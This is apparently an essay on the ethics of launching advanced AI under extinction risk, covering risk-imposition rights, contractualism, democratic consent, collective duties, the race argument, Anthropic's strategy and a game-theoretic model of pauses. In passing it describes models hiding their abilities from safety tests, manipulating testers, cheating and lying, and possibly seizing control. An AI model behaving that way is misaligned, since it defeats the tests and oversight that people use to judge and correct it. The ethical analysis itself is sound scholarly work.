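The arguments for hurrying and for waiting mostly compare how many lives AI might save with how many it might end. Another argument against the AI companies is about rights, and it could succeed even if a launch were expected to save more lives than it ended. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) introduces it by imagining you in the back seat of a taxi with your two closest relatives when a drawbridge ahead begins to lift. The driver asks whether to jump it, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. You would refuse, and it would be outrageous for the driver to jump without asking.

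Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was deciding in August 2025 whether to release GPT-5. The model would be useful to many millions of people, but it might be able and inclined to seize control of the world or kill everyone. Häggström admits three differences between the cases. The first is that you know the odds in the taxi, but nobody has a reliable estimate for a new AI model. The second is that far more is at stake with AI, which could do much more good but puts eight billion lives at risk. The third is that the driver at least asks his passengers, while Altman has asked almost nobody. Häggström thinks all three differences give Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver.

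He is clearly right that developers failed to ask for consent. But high stakes can also favor taking a risk, which is why an ambulance driver may take risks that a taxi driver may not. If GPT-5 would have saved many lives, that would be a stronger reason to release it than saving five minutes is to jump a bridge.

Häggström concludes that it is "morally impermissible" for the companies to keep building more powerful AIs without meaningful guarantees that these won't kill everyone. He doesn't think their safety tests can provide such guarantees, because no finite set of tests covers every situation a model will encounter, a clever model may hide its abilities, and testers are exposed to a model before anyone knows whether it can manipulate them.

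His argument is weaker when applied to a single release than to the whole race. He puts the current risk well into double-digit percentages, which is more plausible for AI development as a whole than for GPT-5 alone. If 35 releases carried a combined 20% risk, the average would be about 0.6% per release, with the early ones probably much less risky than the later ones.

Humanity's survival doesn't show that it was permissible for OpenAI to release GPT-5 and the more capable models that followed. Häggström recalls the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The three who studied the question found this very unlikely, but their report called further work "highly desirable". We now know that the atmosphere couldn't have ignited, but the people in charge didn't know that when they went ahead.

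### The Faust parameter

No one can avoid all risk, so Häggström needs some idea of how much is too much. He borrows a term from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who coined it in February 2023 while working on safety at OpenAI. *Should GPT exist?* defines a person's *Faust parameter* as the highest chance of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Aaronson said his own "might be as high as 0.02", or 2%. Häggström uses the term more broadly, for the highest risk of extinction from AI that someone would accept before wanting to halt development.

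Some readers took the 2% for a forecast. Aaronson explained in a later post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, that it was only the risk he would tolerate. He then gave a forecast, also about 2%, of the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and he favored continuing with "extreme caution".

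A 2% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 160 million expected deaths. Even a one-in-a-million chance amounts to 8,000, which Häggström calls a lot of corpses for one product. But he doesn't base his argument on this calculation, because philosophers dispute how to treat tiny probabilities of enormous losses. He declines to give his own Faust parameter, but says it is far below the present risk.

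A Faust parameter describes the risk one person would accept, which doesn't determine the risk that person may impose on others. A climber who would accept a 2% chance of dying to reach a summit may not force a stranger to take the same chance. People also differ in how much risk they will take. In *Contractualism and risk preferences*, Scharding (2021) objects to two theories of risk, arguing that some people could reasonably reject the thresholds those theories set. If each developer could launch whenever the risk was below their own Faust parameter, the least cautious developer would decide for everyone.

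Häggström adds a warning about applying the same limit to every release. If 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably be acceptable for GPT-6, for the next version of Claude and for every other model. If each release independently carries a 2% risk, the chance of surviving *n* of them is 0.98ⁿ:

| Releases | Chance that humanity survives them all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 34 | 50.3% |
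| 35 | 49.3% |
| 100 | 13% |

If each release carried an independent 2% risk of human extinction, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. To keep the total risk to 2%, developers would have to limit the risk of each release to about 0.06%.

The table treats the risks of the releases as independent, but they aren't if the releases share a source of danger. Suppose there is a 4% chance that the companies' training methods have a deep flaw. If they do, each release has a 50% chance of ending in disaster, and if they don't, no release is dangerous. The first release then carries a 2% risk, as before. But each success is evidence that the methods are sound, and the chance of surviving all 35 releases is about 96%.

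A shared cause can also make several safeguards fail at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk gives the example of three safety valves, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of failing. The chance that all three fail is higher than one in a billion, because a single fire could destroy them all. Similarly, a model clever enough to get past one of a company's safeguards may be able to get past the rest.

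Past success is also limited evidence when each model can do things the last one couldn't. If each release carries a new 2% risk, even given that all the earlier ones went well, then the table is correct. A rule that permits any launch with a risk of at most 2% on current evidence would permit every release in that series.

### Whether there is a right not to be put at risk

Suppose someone plays Russian roulette on a sleeping man, and the chamber turns out to be empty. The man never finds out and suffers no harm. Smith, in *Probability, Normalcy and the Right against Risk Imposition*, thinks the gunman still violated his rights. Anyone would have been justified in using force to protect the man, and no amount of fun for the gunman could have made it acceptable to pull the trigger. So people seem to have a right not to be put at risk, as well as a right not to be harmed.

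If every risk we impose on other people violated their rights, almost everything would be forbidden. Making toast could start a fire that kills a neighbor, and driving through a town puts everyone there in some danger. Philosophers call this the *paralysis problem*. Holm's *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* concludes that the problem seems to rule out a right against being put at risk, unless someone can say which level of risk matters morally and why.

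Smith rejects the obvious answer that people have a right only against risks above some level, such as one in 500,000. In Smith's example, another gunman picks at random from 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet, and fires it at the sleeper. The chance that he kills the sleeper is one in 600,000, which is below the limit, yet he plainly may not do this for fun.

David McCarthy, whom Smith discusses, holds that every risk infringes a right, but that good enough reasons can justify the infringement. For example, you may take a stranger's medicine without permission if you will otherwise die. Smith objects that wanting a slice of toast would then be enough to justify infringing a neighbor's right, which makes rights seem very weak.

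Smith argues that the right protects people from harms that would be a *normal* result of what someone does, meaning harms that would need no special explanation. If the gunman kills the sleeper, the death needs none, because the gun had a bullet in it. If toast kills a neighbor, something else must have gone wrong, such as bad wiring or a broken alarm. For AI, the question is then whether a takeover would need a special explanation. Yudkowsky and Soares think a takeover would happen by default, so on their view a launch resembles roulette. Someone who thinks training usually produces obedient systems would want to know what had gone wrong if one took over. Models already cheat and lie often enough that nobody needs a special explanation when one does, but a takeover would be far more extreme.

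Sven Ove Hansson, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on risk, starts from a right not to be exposed to risk, which other considerations can override. One of these is a fair exchange of risks. For example, I am allowed to endanger you by driving because you are allowed to endanger me in the same way, and we are both better off in a society with cars. More generally, he thinks exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.

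AI companies would currently find it hard to meet this standard. Altman's company may expose a farmer in Malawi to far more risk than she exposes him to. She might still gain overall if AI produced cures that reached her. So Hansson's standard doesn't forbid advanced AI outright, but it requires the exchange to be good for the people at risk, not just for customers and shareholders.

Compensation can make some exchanges fair. Endörfer thinks that when a very beneficial activity harms people, requiring compensation would be a sensible compromise between banning the activity and letting the victims bear the loss. Car insurance works like this, but nobody could be compensated for human extinction.

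Another reason to permit ordinary risks does not depend on exchange. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, counts the rights of people who impose risks as well as those of people exposed to them. Forbidding people to cook or travel would take away most of an ordinary life, which is much more than a company would lose if it were forbidden to release one dangerous system.

In *Imposing Risk* (2017), the legal philosopher John Oberdiek tries to explain what is wrong with imposing a risk that never leads to harm. According to Kenneth Simons's review for Jotwell, Oberdiek compares imposing such a risk to laying a trap on someone's path. Even if she never steps there, she has lost a safe option, and so some of her autonomy. Simons doubts that this is the main complaint. If a surgeon leaves a sponge inside a patient, and it could kill him at any moment whatever he does, the sponge makes none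 of his choices less safe than the others, but he has every reason to object. The danger from a superintelligence would be like the sponge, since ordinary people could do little to avoid it.

Oberdiek's test for which risks are permissible is more useful here. A risk is permissible if nobody could reasonably reject a principle that allows it. To keep the test from forbidding almost everything, he applies it to principles that cover all activities with similar risks and benefits. Amish farmers may get nothing from cars, but they benefit from a general permission to take risks of that size. This works for cars because so many useful activities are about as dangerous. Almost nothing else carries a 2% chance of killing everyone, so there is no general practice of taking such risks that already benefits the farmers.

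### Judging by prospects or by outcomes

Oberdiek's test comes from *contractualism*, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is right if one could justify it to each person it affects. Contractualists compare people's complaints one by one, but they disagree about whether a complaint should depend on the person's prospects before the act or on how the person ends up.

The philosopher Johann Frick argues that we should judge a choice by each person's prospects. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) describes his example. A virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. One vaccine saves every child but paralyzes one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralyzed leg 8 and death 0, the riskier vaccine gives each child an expected 9.99 instead of 8. Frick would choose the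 riskier vaccine because we could tell every child that we did what was best for them. Someone who judges by outcomes would choose the safer one, because about 1,000 children will die from the riskier one and their complaint is stronger than anyone's complaint about a paralyzed leg.

Rüger finds Frick's argument seductive but rejects it. He imagines a villain with 26 hostages in glass boxes. You must choose whether the villain shoots at Zeta, who will die, or at the other 25, who have thicker glass and will survive but be disfigured, with a well-being of 9.5 instead of 10. Contractualists will save Zeta. Now suppose that the boxes are opaque, so any of the hostages could be in the fatal one. Each hostage's expected well-being is about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the fatal box and about 9.52 if he shoots at the others. On Frick's view, you must now let him kill the person in the fatal box,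 though the only change is that nobody can see who that is. Rüger thinks that this change can't matter. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes a compromise on which objective chance weakens a complaint but mere ignorance does not.

Judging by prospects doesn't always favor caution about AI. Suppose that launching a system has a 2% chance of killing everyone and otherwise cures a dying patient, who gains 20 years. Suppose also that a healthy woman of 20, with 60 years ahead of her, gains nothing from the launch. She loses an expected 1.2 years if the system is launched, while the patient loses an expected 19.6 years if it isn't. If these complaints count equally, his is far stronger, and the launch is justified although she never agreed to it. Her complaint is stronger only when the risk is above 25%.

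A contractualist can resist this result by giving more weight to a complaint about being killed than to a complaint about not being saved. If it gets five times the weight, the limit falls from 25% to about 6%. Judging by outcomes doesn't avoid the problem, because somebody may die whichever option we choose. Judging by outcomes while ignoring how unlikely a death is also seems to forbid driving.

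### What could stand in for consent

If everyone agreed to a risk, the complaint about rights would largely disappear. But requiring AI companies to get informed consent from everybody, as doctors must from their patients, would let a single refusal stop a launch. The same rule for roads, dams or power stations would have prevented most of the technology that made people richer. Häggström accepts this, and notes that the closest comparison in the literature is geoengineering (deliberate large-scale changes to the climate). He also quotes Hansson's point that anything short of a veto "leaves individuals without the right to opt out", and so isn't really informed consent.

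When people ask who gave OpenAI the right to release its models, Aaronson responds that nobody gave earlier inventors the right to release the printing press, electric power or the internet. That is a good reply to anyone who demands consent for every upheaval. It is less persuasive when the risk is extinction, since there was no serious reason to think that printing would kill everyone.

Häggström proposes democratic consent as a substitute. He wants elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters are well informed about it, but he saw no such elections in 2025. He would want democratic consent even if AI posed no extinction risk, because successful AI development could transform the labor market and the rest of society.

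Democracies expose people to risks they voted against. A parliament can approve a nuclear power station over the objections of the people who live nearby, and most of them will regard the decision as legitimate if the procedure was fair. But a vote doesn't fully replace consent. If the passengers in the taxi vote two to one to jump the bridge, the third can at least demand to get out first, whereas nobody can opt out of the risk from a superintelligence. Children would also bear that risk, and they can't vote. And Americans are about 4% of humanity, so even a unanimous American vote couldn't authorize a risk to everyone else.

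A vote could therefore justify some risks that a company may not impose on its own authority, especially small ones whose benefits are widely shared. It is much harder to believe that one country's voters could authorize a 10% chance of killing everyone in other countries. A government also does not authorize a risk just by knowing about it and failing to act.

Opinion polls are a weaker substitute for consent. Häggström cites polls from 2023 and 2025 as a sign that a silent majority, at least in the West, favors slowing the race to superintelligence. The later American polls also found opposition to developing it before it is shown to be safe. These results are strong evidence against any company's claim that the public supports it. But they don't show what people would decide about a particular system with a stated risk and stated benefits after hearing both sides, and they leave out most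 of the world. Even if 90% of the people polled favored a launch, their support wouldn't waive the rights of the other 10%.

Some people would accept a high risk. When Häggström wrote that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in exchange for a vastly longer life, a reader answered that they would "absolutely" accept 1% and seriously consider 20%. The reply was that people should at least be asked first. The exchange shows why a vote is better than either side's guess about what the public would want.

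### Whether people have a right to the technology

The reader who would accept a 20% risk might have a fatal disease, and might ask what right anyone has to withhold the cure. An argument from consent allows people to risk their own lives. If an AI system designs an untested drug, the argument gives no reason to withhold it from a dying patient who agrees to take it, because the danger falls on the patient. But nobody can launch a superintelligence that endangers only volunteers, and the patient can't consent on other people's behalf.

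The right to life can be a reason to build AI as well as a reason to restrict it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* notes that the UN agency UNESCO has encouraged states to use effective AI to improve health and protect the right to life, for example during disease outbreaks. So a government that blocked a safe and effective system would owe a justification to the people the system might have saved. But it doesn't follow that they have a right to be saved in a way that endangers everyone else. In Foot's case, the five drowning people have no right to be rescued by someone who must run over the man on the road to reach them.

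People who block a technology can also put others in danger. Aaronson gives the example of activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s, believing they were saving the world. In his view, they made it so expensive that countries burned more fossil fuels, which contributed to today's climate crisis. If he is right, the activists share responsibility for a risk that other people didn't agree to. A ban on AI could be criticized in the same way if it led people to rely on something more dangerous. Leaving people with diseases they already have is different, because the ban didn't cause the diseases.

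Driverless cars raise the question on a smaller scale. Project Syndicate's *Self-Driving Cars and AI Ethics* mentions an argument for putting them on city streets even while they are less safe than human drivers, because this will save many more lives in the long run. The pedestrians who would die this year didn't agree to die to save others later. But if the early deaths are few, each pedestrian may have a better chance of living to old age with early deployment than without it, and then Frick could justify early deployment to each of them. A city can also try a few cars and withdraw them if they do badly, whereas developers who launch a superintelligence may not get a second attempt.

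### Why a "must not" is easier to establish

A critic who argues that a developer must not launch a system has to show that, on the available evidence, the launch would seriously endanger other people, that nothing adequately substitutes for their consent, and that the benefits to them don't justify the danger. The critic doesn't have to say what the developer should do instead or show that not launching would have the best results.

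Anyone who argues that a developer *must* launch a system has to show that it would save lives, that nothing safer would save them nearly as soon, and that the sacrifice isn't more than morality can demand. They also have to rebut the case for a prohibition and show that the launch is permissible, since nobody has a duty to do what they must not do.

Prohibitions are also easier to follow all at once than duties to help. A company can obey every rule against endangering people by not launching its dangerous systems, but it can't pursue every project that might save lives, because the projects compete for the same money and staff. Some duties to help are still clearer than some prohibitions. Someone who can pull a drowning child from a pond at no risk obviously must, while it's hard to say whether one may tell a white lie. But launching superintelligence, unlike that rescue, would put other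 people's lives at risk.

Whether the prohibition applies depends on the size of the risk. Even Häggström would not object to a risk of 10⁻³⁰. Nobody knows exactly where the limit lies, but a 2% chance of death is 20,000 times the risk of a 35-mile bicycle ride, and a company that imposed it on everyone without authorization would exceed any plausible limit unless the benefits to those at risk were extraordinary. Someone who thinks the real risk is one in a billion can accept all of this and deny that the prohibition applies. The prohibition covers only acts that create such a risk, so companies could still sell safe systems and do research that endangers nobody.

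Häggström wants developers to show restraint, but he also calls for "fierce regulation", first in the United States and then by international agreement. Even if a company must not launch, the claim that a government must stop it needs a separate argument, like the one for a ban.

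## Who must act, and whether rivals change the duty

Someone who shows that a company must not launch a dangerous system has told the company what to do. "Society must stop the race to superintelligence" is harder to obey, because society itself doesn't pass laws, own computers or meet to make decisions, so it isn't clear that it can act at all.

Most philosophers accept that *ought implies can*, meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they can't do. A doctor has no duty to save a patient whom no treatment could save. But being unwilling is different from being unable. The philosopher David Estlund argues that a selfish man doesn't escape a duty because he can't bring himself to care about other people. Similarly, governments that lack the political will for an AI treaty may still have a duty to agree on one.

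People can also be responsible for their own inability to act. In a 1984 example from Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, Adams promises to meet Brown at six, then goes to a movie so far away that he can't get back in time. Sinnott-Armstrong thinks Adams still ought to meet Brown at six, although he can't. Defenders of "ought implies can" reply that Adams no longer has that duty, but did wrong when he went to the movie. On either account, a government that ignored AI until nobody could control it couldn't excuse itself by saying that control had become impossible.

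### Whether an unorganized crowd can have a duty

In "Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?" (1970), Virginia Held imagines strangers in a subway car who watch one passenger attack another. Together they could easily stop the attacker, and any reasonable person could see what to do. Held thinks the strangers could be responsible as a group if they did nothing. In another case, passersby find a man trapped in a collapsed building, disagree about how to free him, and let him die. Held blames them for failing to organize themselves into a group that could choose a method, but not for failing to use the right one, since it isn't obvious which method that is.

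AI policy is more like the collapsed building, because people who agree about the danger still disagree about whether to ban superintelligence, slow down or build defenses. If Held is right, their first shared duty is to set up a way to decide.

Stephanie Collins argues in *Group Duties* (2019) that a group can have duties only if it has a procedure for making decisions, as states and companies do. Suppose strangers on a beach could save a swimmer only by forming a human chain. On her view the crowd has no duty, but each person has a duty to take steps toward a rescue, such as calling to the others and reaching for the nearest hand. Anne Schwenkenbecher thinks the strangers can hold the duty jointly, without becoming a new agent, if they can act together. But in 2013 she denied that all humans jointly have a duty to stop climate change, because billions of people can't act together in this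 way. Bill Wringe had argued that humanity can have such a duty without being an agent, because the duty can be addressed to individual people, who are agents.

The dispute affects who has done wrong if no one acts, but it has much less effect on what anyone should do now, because all of these philosophers would ask individual people and organizations to do their part. The claim that "humanity must stop" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies what each person or organization should do.

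### From humanity to particular agents

Different agents can do different parts of it:

| Agent | What it can do | What it can't do alone |
|---|---|---|
| The US or Chinese government | Restrict AI development at home and negotiate abroad | Stop the other country |
| A country that makes advanced chips or the machines for producing them | Restrict sales and help track the chips | Set rules for how buyers train AI |
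| An AI company | Hold back its own systems | Hold back its rivals' systems |
| An employee | Refuse work, resign, warn the public, organize colleagues | Change the company's policy |
| A voter | Vote and campaign | Change the law |

Only the first three could slow AI much by themselves. But a person who can't stop the race may still have a duty to help create an agent that can, if the effort isn't too great and has some chance of success. The AI workers who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter acted roughly as Collins's account would require. None of them could slow the industry alone, so they asked a government to help build the means of slowing it. Governments have also taken a small step. Amodei mentions that the White House has moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

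In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks Amodei who should act. Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere, but doesn't want AI companies to police themselves. He asks who would pay the outside evaluators Amodei wants to place inside the companies. If the evaluators earn a fifth of what company staff earn, Karpf expects them to apply for jobs at the companies. If the industry's funders match staff salaries, the evaluators depend on the people they are supposed to check. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in a fraud scandal in 2001.

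Karpf gives good reasons for governments to set and enforce the pace, but a company must still hold back its own dangerous system if governments fail to act, just as a factory that knows it is poisoning a river must stop even if no inspector comes. Companies would find it harder to slow down together without government help, partly because competitors who agree to limit what they produce may break antitrust law. The duty to make everyone hold back therefore falls mainly on governments.

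### The race argument

Companies and governments often answer that holding back would achieve nothing, or would make things worse, because a rival would go ahead. In its simplest form, the argument is:

1. Someone will build powerful AI whatever we do.
2. It is better for us to build it than for them to.
3. So we must build it.

In the national version, "we" are usually the United States or the democracies and "they" are China or authoritarian states. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* quotes the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which warned that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute pointed out that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan for superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion. Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

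In the company version, "they" are less careful developers. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to think and behave, Askell and Carlsmith call the company's strategy "a calculated bet". They write that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. They also concede that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure.

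Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) applies the same reasoning to pauses. Until February 2026, the policy committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. The company now argues that if one developer paused while others went on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation hasn't arisen yet. The company promises a delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. In other cases it says it would "strongly consider" pausing, but makes no promise.

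The race argument is invalid as stated. Its second premise compares a world where only we build powerful AI with one where only they do. But if they will build it whatever we do, our choice is whether they build it alone or we both build it. Two builders could be worse than either one alone, because each may cut corners to beat the other.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that existing developers have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. A new company then enters with a 25% chance of building superintelligence first, and would run only a 10% risk if it did. If its entry changed nothing else, the overall risk would fall to 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 20% = 17.5%. But the extra competition may make the other developers hurry. If their risk rises above about 23.3%, the new company's entry has increased the overall risk, even though its own risk is less than half of theirs.

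### Whether a safety-minded company should build

Anthropic's defenders and critics disagree largely about how its presence changes what other companies do. Amodei thinks it improves their behavior. He says the "Race to the Top" means setting an example that competitors have to match, not hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in it. He admits that this works better when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the field.

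*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team and quit in the late summer of 2026, partly over doubts that the company's existence had made the world better off. Zarkesh credits Anthropic with useful safety research, help with regulation and real sacrifices, but argues that it sped up the race by advancing the frontier, pressuring OpenAI and Google, and releasing models whose outputs Chinese developers could use to train their own. Zarkesh also thinks Anthropic's hostility toward competitors and China has made cooperation harder.

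The public dispute sharpened on 18 November 2026, when critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, report that the Center for AI Safety led the campaign, that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week, and that the share sale raised over $81 billion. The signers accuse Anthropic of weakening its safety pledges and of a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". They include the moral philosophers Jeff McMahan, Peter Railton and R. Jay Wallace. Some signers want AI development to pause and others want it to go faster, so they can't all agree on what Anthropic should have done instead.

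The Statement doesn't directly answer the race argument, because a company could have weakened its pledges and still be safer than its rivals. But the accusation bears on the second premise, since the case for "better us than them" depends on how differently "we" would behave. If competition makes a careful company act more like its rivals, having it at the frontier does less good, while any harm from its speeding up the race remains.

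CA23 (2026) opposes Anthropic's strategy in a pseudonymous forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, but acknowledges that commercial success brings influence over policy and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. CA23 believes the company plans to build the most capable AI it can control and then use its lead over competitors to do safety research, but expects that lead to be less than a month.

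Nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic, so the evidence doesn't settle whether its effect has been good. Even if its effect so far has been bad, it might do more good now by staying open than by closing, since its competitors wouldn't slow back down. Zarkesh, too, thinks Anthropic is in an extraordinary position to influence AI for the better, and asks former colleagues to question the company's beliefs.

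### George and the keener chemist

Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973, in "A Critique of Utilitarianism". George has a doctorate in chemistry, poor health and small children, and he can't find work. An older colleague offers him a job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague points out that if George refuses, the job will go to another chemist who has no such objections and will pursue the research with more zeal.

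A utilitarian would tell George to take the job, since his family will be better off and the weapons will develop more slowly. Williams objected that this treats George as a mere channel for good results. George's opposition to weapons research is one of the commitments he has built his life around, not just another preference to weigh against everybody else's. Williams also thought that each person is specially responsible for his own actions, as opposed to other people's.

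One could object that by declining, George avoids taking part himself while strangers bear the consequences. This objection is serious if his presence would prevent many deaths. But few people would say that George acts *wrongly* if he declines. At most, the facts about the keener chemist make it permissible for George to take a job that would otherwise be wrong to take.

The case also favors the race argument more than the real one does. George would fill the only vacancy, so his accepting keeps the keener chemist out, whereas a new AI company doesn't take its rivals' place. George also helps by working slowly, but a company that wants to influence the frontier has to keep up with it. If the laboratory would hire both chemists and George could keep his job only by matching his colleague's results, he would have little reason to think that joining would slow the weapons' development.

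Christopher Kutz, another philosopher who signed the statement against Anthropic, has argued that people can be accountable for joining in a harm even if it would have happened without them. In *Complicity* (2000), he discusses the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945. So many planes took part that each airman could truthfully say the city would have burned without him. If that were a complete defense, nobody would be accountable for Dresden. The leading AI developers could each give the same defense, so at least one of them needs a better one. A company whose participation really lowers the risk has a better defense, because it can tell the people it endangers that they are safer with it taking part.

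### Whether the company would carry out its plan

A company that enters the race to make it safer has a plan with several stages. It will reach the frontier, find out when its models become too dangerous, and then hold back. The first stage does good only if the later ones follow. This is the structure of the Professor Procrastinate case, in which a professor could accept a book review and write it, but in fact would accept and never write it. The options rank in the same order:

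| | The professor | The company |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Accept and write the review | Build, and hold back when necessary |
| Middling | Decline | Stay out |
| Worst | Accept and don't write it | Build, and never hold back |

*Actualists*, such as Jackson and Pargetter, think that whether someone ought to do something depends on what they would actually do afterward. On this view, if the company would not hold back, it ought to stay out. *Possibilists* think that people ought to do whatever is part of the best course of action open to them over time. On this view, the company ought to build because it could build and hold back, even if it won't.

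Possibilism implies that the professor ought to accept even though this will lead to the worst result. Actualism has the opposite fault of letting people's vices excuse them. Suppose a man would burn down a shop if he didn't rob it. An actualist seems forced to say that he ought to rob it, even though he could go home instead. Douglas Portmore defends a view between the two, that people ought to follow the best course they can *secure* by what they decide now. If the professor could make sure of writing the review by promising to pay the editor a large fine if it is late, he ought to make that promise and accept. If nothing he could do now would make him write it, he ought to decline.

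Portmore's view suggests judging a safety-minded company by whether it can bind itself now to hold back later. Anthropic's promises bind it only weakly, because the company judges when they apply and can rewrite the policy. It admits that it often won't have enough information to tell whether they apply. Zarkesh remembers that the bar seemed very high for any decision that risked falling behind. But Anthropic has recently delayed a training run and given outside evaluators access to its work. These actions are better evidence of what it would do than a promise, though holding back for a few weeks is easier than holding back for years. A law that could block its training runs would bind the company much more tightly, which gives it a moral reason to support such a law, in addition to any commercial reasons.

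The company may also have less control over its future conduct than a person has. Possibilists treat an agent's own later choices as open but take other people's choices as given. Anthropic now has public shareholders and may have different leaders in five years. To the extent that those shareholders and leaders will make the later decisions, even a possibilist should ask what they would actually do.

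The same test applies to a country. Some Americans want the United States to lead in AI so that it has time to work on safety. This is a reason to lead only if the government would use the lead for that work rather than to go faster.

### From a permission to a "must"

Suppose that a company passes all of these tests. It would make the race safer, and it would hold back when it should. The race argument then gives it a good answer to the complaint that it endangers people without their consent, because those people would be in more danger without it. That supports the claim that the company *may* build. To conclude that it *must*, someone would have to add at least these premises:

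- The reduction in danger is large enough to create a duty, and not just a reason.
- The company couldn't reduce the danger as much in a less harmful way, such as by doing safety research without training frontier models or by campaigning for a treaty.
- Building isn't forbidden for some other reason, such as the rights of the people at risk.
- The duty falls on this company in particular.

The second of these is the hardest to defend. Money and talent that go into a frontier company can't also go into a treaty campaign or an independent laboratory. Advocates can answer that safety research needs access to frontier models and that governments listen to the companies that build them. These are good points, but the benefits have to outweigh whatever the company adds to the race.

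A state has duties to its own citizens, so the national version can meet the last condition more easily. If a hostile government were about to gain control over every other country, and only a rival program could prevent it, a democratic government might well have a duty to build. But that duty would depend on the duty to protect citizens and on strong claims about what the rival would do. The claim that a rival will build it if we don't isn't enough, just as a government has no duty to torture some prisoners more gently before a rival can torture them.

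### When a pause serves each state's own interest

Critics of a moratorium usually say that self-interest rules it out, whatever morality requires. They argue that if the other side pauses, we can win by racing, and if it races, we must race to avoid losing. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma* when both sides would be better off if both paused. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (May 2026), Edward Roussel and six colleagues found that the critics' argument holds only under certain conditions.

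Their model has two states, each of which either races or pauses. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. Pausing means halting temporarily to make AI as safe as possible, and a paused state can still win later, with no risk. The payoffs are:

- 1 for winning safely;
- 1 − *W* for losing to a rival that wins safely, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1;
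- −*C* for both states if either loses control.

In the model, *C* can be greater than 1, so a catastrophe can be worse than a victory is good. Earlier work on AI races by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman didn't allow this. The chance of winning depends on how far ahead one state is and on how uncertain the path to superintelligence is. Racing improves a state's chances against a rival that pauses.

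Suppose the winner takes everything (*W* = 1), the states are evenly matched and the uncertainty is low. Each then has a 50% chance of winning if both make the same choice, but a state that races while the other pauses has an 82% chance. The model's formulas give these expected payoffs to one of the states:

| What the two states do | *C* = 1 | *C* = 3 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
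| It races, its rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| It pauses, its rival races | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |

When *C* is below about 1.6, racing is better whatever the rival does, as the critics say. When *C* is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state does best by copying the other, so a mutual pause is stable, but so is a mutual race. Above about 8.9, pausing is better even if the rival races. On these assumptions, a state that considers catastrophe ten times as far below defeat as victory is above defeat should pause alone out of self-interest.

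A smaller prize makes pausing more attractive. If *W* is 0.7, a mutual pause becomes stable when *C* is above about 0.8. Doubling the uncertainty while the winner still takes everything has about the same effect, because racing then improves a state's chances by less. But if one state is far enough ahead to have an 88% chance of winning an even contest, and *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the state behind it races in the hope of overtaking.

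The model favors a pause in one respect, by assuming that a state that pauses and later wins does so without risk. It also lets each state choose only once and leaves out secret cheating. More than two competitors would probably make a pause harder to sustain. The essay *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, grants that problems of trust and verification could prevent a pause that both sides want. It also concludes from current investment that the major powers still seem to value the prize more than they fear the danger. So the model refutes the claim that a moratorium *must* be against a state's interest, but doesn't show that one would serve American or Chinese interests now.

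The essay is explicitly not a moral appeal. A moral argument would have to count people whom the model leaves out, including the nearly four-fifths of humanity who live outside the United States and China. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 15% if both states race, about 12% if only one pauses, because the other will probably win, and zero if both pause. For people in other countries, most of the benefit therefore comes from an agreement between the two. That supports a strong duty on both governments to seek one, and a weaker duty on either to pause alone.

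### Whether someone will build it anyway

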